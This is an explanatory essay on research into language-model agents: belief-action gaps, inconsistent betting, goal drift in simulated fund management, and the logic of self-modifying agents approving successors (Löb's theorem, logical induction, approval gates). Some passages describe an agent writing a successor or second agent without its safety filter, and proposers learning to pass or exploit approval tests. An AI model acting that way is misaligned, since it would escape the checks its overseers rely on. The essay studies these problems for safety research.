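The result is less clearly about beliefs than it seems. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10. If they were independent, then in half of all games one choice is better whatever the opponent does, so the player needs no belief about the opponent in those games. In the example that Sobotka and colleagues print, the payoffs are 9.6 or 7.9 for B and 4.2 or 4.4 for A, yet the player in the printed history chooses A in at least two of eight rounds. A model that does this is failing to use information it has, but that information is the numbers in its prompt, which it has failed to compare,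 rather than a hidden estimate.

The researchers also wrote the decoded estimate into the prompt as text. This changed the model's choices a great deal but did not consistently earn it more points. It did help with the model's preference for the letter A. Without the estimate in the prompt, the model often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the better choice, but gave B a much lower probability when B was better. With the estimate, it chose more evenly between the letters and picked B more often when B was better.

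GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, had almost no gap in games with two choices, but the gap returned in games with three. For this test the researchers had to rely on the model's stated beliefs because they had no access to its activations.

In other games the beliefs themselves are poor. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compares models' stated beliefs about hidden information with the beliefs that ideal players would have. It measures the distance as the amount of probability that must move to turn one set of beliefs into the other. The models' beliefs were 0.25 to 0.29 away from the ideal, compared with 0.34 to 0.35 for spreading probability evenly over every possibility. But in situations where their actions responded to the state of the game at all, Qwen's actions fitted its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, and Mistral's 17. OLMo's fitted no better than chance. Qwen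 and Mistral would probably gain more from having better beliefs than from acting on their beliefs more consistently.

### Bets against stated beliefs

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet in line with their stated beliefs. They had seven models estimate probabilities for 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave each model $100 and the market's probability, and asked it to bet.

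A bettor whose probability p is higher than the market's probability m should bet on "yes". To make her money grow as fast as possible in the long run, she should bet the fraction (p − m) / (1 − m) of it. With p = 0.554 and m = 0.454, this is 0.1 / 0.546, or about $18.30 out of $100.

The models bet on the side their beliefs favoured at most 79% of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Most of the models could calculate which side to bet on. In a control test with a fair coin and a market that priced heads at 25% or 75%, six of the seven models always bet on the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also bet exactly the right amount.

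However, the models' beliefs may have changed between the question and the bet. Pal and colleagues first asked for a probability without mentioning the market. The betting prompt then gave the market's figure and told the model to form its own estimate, so the model may have bet on a new one. The published betting prompt also contains a worked example of a bet on "yes" but none of a bet on "no", which might have biased the bets. In most cases, the models chose the same side whether Pal and colleagues told them to maximise their expected money or its long-run growth. An interpretationist could therefore conclude that the models had steady beliefs and that their earlier probabilities were poor reports of them. The models Smolin and Wilder tested, several of them newer, gave probabilities that predicted their decisions much better.

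Another of their experiments shows that more information can make a model's beliefs worse. Each model received some of a patient's measurements, such as age and blood glucose, and judged whether the patient had diabetes. It then received the rest, which were also true and relevant, and judged again. For every model except GPT-4o, the second judgement predicted the actual diagnosis less well than the first. The models had to answer with a single letter, and might have used the extra measurements better if they had been able to reason first.

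Instructions made a model slightly more consistent when Pal and colleagues challenged its answers. A consistent model should defend its answers more often when it is more confident in them. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about the others raised its consistency score from about 0.59 to 0.75, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 is perfect consistency.

### Goal drift

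An agent can also lose its goal over a long task even though the goal is still stated in its prompt, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this by having models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent, for example, to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received emails and news articles pressuring it to pursue profit, but none instructed it to change its goal.

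Telling the agent that the stated goal was its only goal, and that it should ignore the other one, removed most of the drift under this pressure. But the same wording was not enough when the agent first had to pursue profit and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 such runs, though in the hardest ones it was sometimes slow to sell those it already held.

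Context length was not the main cause of the drift. Most models drifted much less when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. When they instead replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, the models drifted more as the nonsense accumulated. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier replies, although most of the statistical comparisons behind this explanation were not significant.

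At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent what its goal was. Agents that had drifted further were more likely to name the wrong goal. Their purchases may therefore have fitted the goal they had by then. If so, their beliefs, goals and plans agreed at each moment, and the only failure was that the goal changed. The belief-action gap would miss this because it measures actions against the agent's values at the time. A checker can detect the drift only if it has its own copy of the original goal.

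Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Their drift score is

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

so a fund with 80% in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Over 30 steps of pressure, every newer model scored close to zero. The researchers then had each of them take over a fund from GPT-4o mini, along with the full record of how GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

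In a longer test, the agents took over after GPT-4o mini failed to switch from cutting emissions to making profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a drift score of zero within ten steps. Most of the others recognised that the goal was now profit and put each new quarter's money into profitable stocks, but they kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited, even though the system prompt required them to use the whole budget. Like Nadia with her driving test, they had a goal but left out a necessary means to it. A program could catch this by calculating the drift score each quarter.

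GPT-5-mini drifted only when the system prompt omitted the fact that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Menon and colleagues conclude that some apparent drift comes from an unclear goal, where the model lacks information that the prompt could supply. Adding this fact made little difference for most of the other models.

A model's obedience to its system prompt also did not predict whether it would drift. When the system prompt gave one goal and a user's message gave the opposite one, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two from the GPT-5 family, yet it readily adopted GPT-4o mini's drift. GPT-5.1's resilience presumably comes from its training, but the models differ in too many ways for the experiment to show which part of the training caused it.

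The agents had only two goals to choose between, and the researchers ran each version ten times. In a second simulation, the agent had to keep an emergency room queue sorted by a given rule, and most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's mistakes. Sorting a queue involves fewer decisions than running a fund, and a new agent can re-sort the whole queue in one step. For longer tasks, a developer could give the new agent the goal and the current state of the work without the old agent's transcript, so that it has no pattern to copy.

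## Whether built-in rules survive when an agent can rewrite itself

The courier's loop kept it from acting on plans it believed impossible because the same `filter` and `reconsider` code ran on every pass. Suppose the courier can also write programs, and works out that a faster version of itself would deliver more parcels. The filter checks routes but not programs, so the courier could write a successor with no filter and hand the van over to it without breaking any of its own rules. A designer who wants the rules to last might let the courier install a successor only after it has reasoned about how the new program will behave, which means the courier also has to reason about its own rules.

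### Approving a successor by proof

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. These agents act only on proof. Suppose a courier works the same way, taking an action a only if its formal theory T proves S(a), the statement that a is safe. T includes basic arithmetic, which is enough to describe programs and proofs. Let □P be the statement that T proves P. The courier is considering a successor with the same theory and the same rule but faster code.

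1. The courier reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will take an action a only if T proves S(a).
2. To approve the successor, the courier must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.
3. It cannot check the actions one by one, because it does not know which ones the successor will take. If it could work them all out beforehand, it would hardly need a faster successor.
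4. It therefore needs a general premise: for every action a, if T proves S(a), then a is safe. In symbols, this is □S(a) → S(a).

The premise goes beyond the courier's existing reliance on T's proofs, because the courier needs only one proof to take one action. But an agent that delegates has to affirm in advance every judgement the other agent might make, as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out. The paper adds that an agent considering modifying itself cannot even affirm that its present reasoning is sound.

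### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. With ⊢ for "proves", this is:

If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

So T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements it already proves. If T proved □S(x) → S(x) for every action x, it would also prove S(a), where a is driving onto the closed bridge, and the courier would be free to drive onto it.

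If T proved the general premise "whatever T proves is true", it would prove □P → P for every P. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove every P, including 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. When P is "0 = 1", □P → P amounts to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's earlier result that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

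The proof resembles the argument that the moon is made of green cheese. That argument used a conditional about its own truth. Löb's uses a conditional about its own provability, which one can write in the language of arithmetic:

- (N) If T proves N, then P.

Suppose T proves □P → P. The rest takes four steps:

1. If T proves N, it also proves □N, because T can verify any proof it contains. N is the conditional □N → P, so T then proves P by modus ponens.
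2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so T proves □N → □P.
3. Together with □P → P, this gives □N → P, which is N. So T proves N.
4. Since T proves N, it proves □N, and from □N and N it proves P.

Nothing paradoxical happens here. The theorem only limits which statements of the form □P → P a consistent theory can prove.

A version of the problem also affects logics of belief. Many of them assume that an agent's beliefs are consistent and that the agent believes every theorem of the logic. Such an agent therefore believes that its own beliefs are consistent, which Löb's theorem rules out. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, including KD45, become inconsistent once they contain sentences that refer to themselves as N does, and offers two replacements. Rao and Georgeff used KD45 for the beliefs of BDI agents.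 Their logic stays consistent as long as it cannot express a sentence like N, but this restriction also prevents it from describing an agent that reasons about its own proofs.

### Adding the missing premise

If T cannot prove that it is consistent, one can add the claim as an axiom. Write Con(T) for "T is consistent", and build a series:

- T₀ = T
- T₁ = T₀ + Con(T₀)
- T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁)

Each theory proves that the one before it is consistent, but none proves its own consistency, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to all of them.

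Alan Turing studied such series in his 1938 Princeton dissertation. He extended them past infinity by combining T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the rest into one theory, adding the statement that this theory is consistent, and continuing from there. He found that a series of this kind can prove any true statement of the form "every whole number passes this mechanical test". In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that such series can reach every truth of arithmetic if each stage adds a statement of trust stronger than consistency. But one can describe the infinite stages in many ways, and only some descriptions yield a given truth. Choosing one that does can be as hard as finding out whether the statement is true.

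The courier also needs its successor's theory to be sound, meaning that everything the theory proves is true, and consistency does not guarantee this. If T is consistent, it cannot refute the statement "T is inconsistent", so adding that statement to T as an axiom produces a theory that is consistent but proves something false. A successor that used such a theory might prove false statements about safety too. One can build a similar series by adding to each theory the claim that the previous one is sound, but again no theory in the series proves its own soundness.

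The courier's problem resembles Carroll's regress, except that the courier applies its rules to each addition, which the Tortoise never does. Each addition therefore lets the courier prove something new. It fails only to prove that its rules are reliable, and it can use them without such a proof, as Boghossian's concert-goer used modus ponens. The courier is in trouble only because it requires a proof before it approves a successor. The mind in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay had the opposite problem, since it could accept a proof about its design but had no process to act on it.

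### What tiling agents can do, and what it costs

One possible way round the obstacle is to give each successor a theory one step lower in the series. A courier that reasons with the fifth theory can approve a successor that reasons with the fourth, because the fifth includes the claim that the fourth is sound. That successor can approve one that uses the third, and so on. After five replacements, the courier reasons with T alone and can't approve another successor that relies on T's proofs.

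Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions for an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next by proof, and no agent's theory falls below a strength chosen at the start. But if one agent's theory proves that its successor's theory is consistent, the successor's theory cannot contain everything in the first agent's theory, or it would prove its own consistency. So no agent in the sequence can use this method to approve a successor that accepts all its axioms and some more, which is an awkward limit for an agent meant to improve itself.

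An agent that could fully trust successors with its own theory and rule would face a different problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose the courier somehow had this trust and had to charge its battery at some point. It reasons that if it waits until tomorrow, tomorrow's courier will act only on a proof that the battery eventually gets charged, and that whatever that courier proves is true. It concludes that waiting is safe. Every later courier reasons the same way, so the battery never gets charged. An agent that trusts its successors too freely may therefore never take a step its goal requires, even though its reasoning looks valid each day.

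Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said they had only partly solved the puzzle. They extended the constructions to environments the agent only partly knows and, crudely, to probabilities, but left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

Löb's theorem keeps the courier from proving that everything T proves is true, but not from proving particular facts about a successor's code. For example, the proof that the courier's loop never carries out a step the courier believes impossible did not depend on the plan library. The courier could give the same proof for a successor that kept the loop and replaced the library, without claiming that T is sound. Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle when the successor's safety depends on what the successor will later prove.

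*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests a matching restriction on which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. For the courier, the designer could freeze the loop and leave the plan library open. This protects the filter but also means it never improves. The restriction also has to cover programs that the courier starts elsewhere, since a new plan might be to launch a second agent without a filter and give it the keys.

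### Replacing proof with probability

An agent that does not insist on certainty can trust its own later judgement. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives every statement in a formal language a probability and refines these probabilities as it computes. The paper explains the algorithm as a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the algorithm's probability for the statement. Prices that change over time form a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

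Such an algorithm can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Consider the statement "Today's price of this statement is below 50 cents." If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the statement would be true and traders would profit by buying it. If the price were clearly above 50 cents, the statement would be false and traders would profit by selling it. The price therefore settles close to 50 cents, and no contradiction follows.

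The self-trust result concerns what the algorithm expects of its later self. Let Pₙ be its probabilities on day n and Pₘ its probabilities on some later day m. Then, roughly,

Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) > p) ≳ p

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero as n grows". If the courier supposes that after an afternoon's thought it will be more than 90% sure that a route is safe, it is already about 90% sure, or more, on that supposition. The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "more than p" with a gradual one, because statements like the one about 50 cents would otherwise cause trouble at the boundary. In a shorter account of the work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list this trust among the properties that follow from the market criterion alone.

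The algorithm can expect its later beliefs to be reliable without having proved that they are, which is close to what the courier lacked. But the guarantee holds only in the long run. On any given day the algorithm may be badly wrong, and its early probabilities can be almost anything. The theorem also covers only later stages of the same algorithm, so the courier cannot use it to decide whether to trust a successor with different code. And it concerns beliefs, whereas the courier has to decide whether to rewrite itself.

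In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. They study agents that maximise expected utility and are "updateless", meaning that each chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it would face.

An agent that can rewrite itself never strictly prefers to do so if it chooses its whole policy at once and results depend only on its outward behaviour. The proof is short. Any policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart that behaves the same way without it, and is therefore just as good. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one computation makes no later decisions that it would need to trust.

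A more realistic agent makes each choice separately, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone offers the agent $10 for pressing a green button on two occasions, $5 for pressing a red one on both, and nothing for a mixture. The agent's memory of the first press is erased before the second. Let q be the probability it gives to its other press being green. The expected payoff is then 10q dollars for pressing green and 5(1 − q) for pressing red, so red looks better whenever q is below 1/3. An agent that expects itself to press red will do so and earn $5, but it would earn $10 if it rewrote itself to choose both presses together.

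Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind does not strictly prefer to modify itself if there are no such traps and several other assumptions hold. They assume, for example, that each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation and does not force further modifications. The agent must know that it will follow its decision rule later, but it need not know what it will do. It must still estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it knew which choice that would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an undated follow-up, proposes weakening this assumption to allow an error whose average shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

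These results give conditions under which an agent would choose not to rewrite itself, but they don't show whether its rules are good. A courier that maximises deliveries and treats its filter as an obstacle fails the conditions, because it expects to gain by changing how it responds to closed roads. Demski and colleagues call their theorems sketches and have not yet combined them with logical induction, which doesn't support a satisfactory version of updateless choice.

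### Trusting a successor on evidence

Many people who build AI systems would say that none of this concerns them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI became successful when researchers turned from logic to statistical learning. It also argues that proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistics, since an agent that proves its route is safe has to rely on assumptions about its sensors and memory that it cannot prove. On this view, the courier should test its successor on a few thousand simulated deliveries and install it if it does well. A courier that runs on a language model would have little alternative, because nobody knows how to prove much about what a large set of weights will do.

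The objection is right about proofs that a road is open. It is weaker against proofs about programs, since whether the code calls `filter` before every step depends only on the code, not on the weather on the bridge. Test results are also weaker evidence for a long line of successors than for a single one. If each replacement has a 99.9% chance of keeping the rule about closed roads, and the chances are independent, the rule has only a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of surviving a thousand replacements. Testing also can't fully cover a permanent change, because, as Demski and colleagues note, an agent that makes one will never have seen all the consequences.

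Tests also fail when the proposed successor can exploit them. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines a gate as any procedure that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. It proves that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof describes a program that runs the gate on its own code, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. The result still holds if the gate can make random choices and is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. It also holds if the gate only has to pick one improvement from any list of proposals that contains one, because whoever writes the list can use the same construction.

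Part of this result is acceptable to a designer. A gate that rejects whatever it cannot verify makes only one of the two kinds of mistake, turning down some good successors, and that is tolerable for a courier that already works. The troublesome program is also deliberately constructed, and a proposer may never write one by accident. It may learn to, however, if it is rewarded for proposals that pass.

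Moser and colleagues show that a gate can meet both demands if it answers only a limited version of the question. It runs each of a fixed number of proposals for a fixed time and accepts one that scores higher than the present agent. But they also construct a chain of updates in which every step raises this limited score and lowers the true one. Suppose the courier tests each successor on a simulated one-hour shift. It might approve a series of successors that each deliver faster in that hour by running the battery harder, but strand the van a little earlier in the afternoon than the one before. A full-day test would reject them, but it would still pass a successor that skipped the maintenance due at the end of the week.
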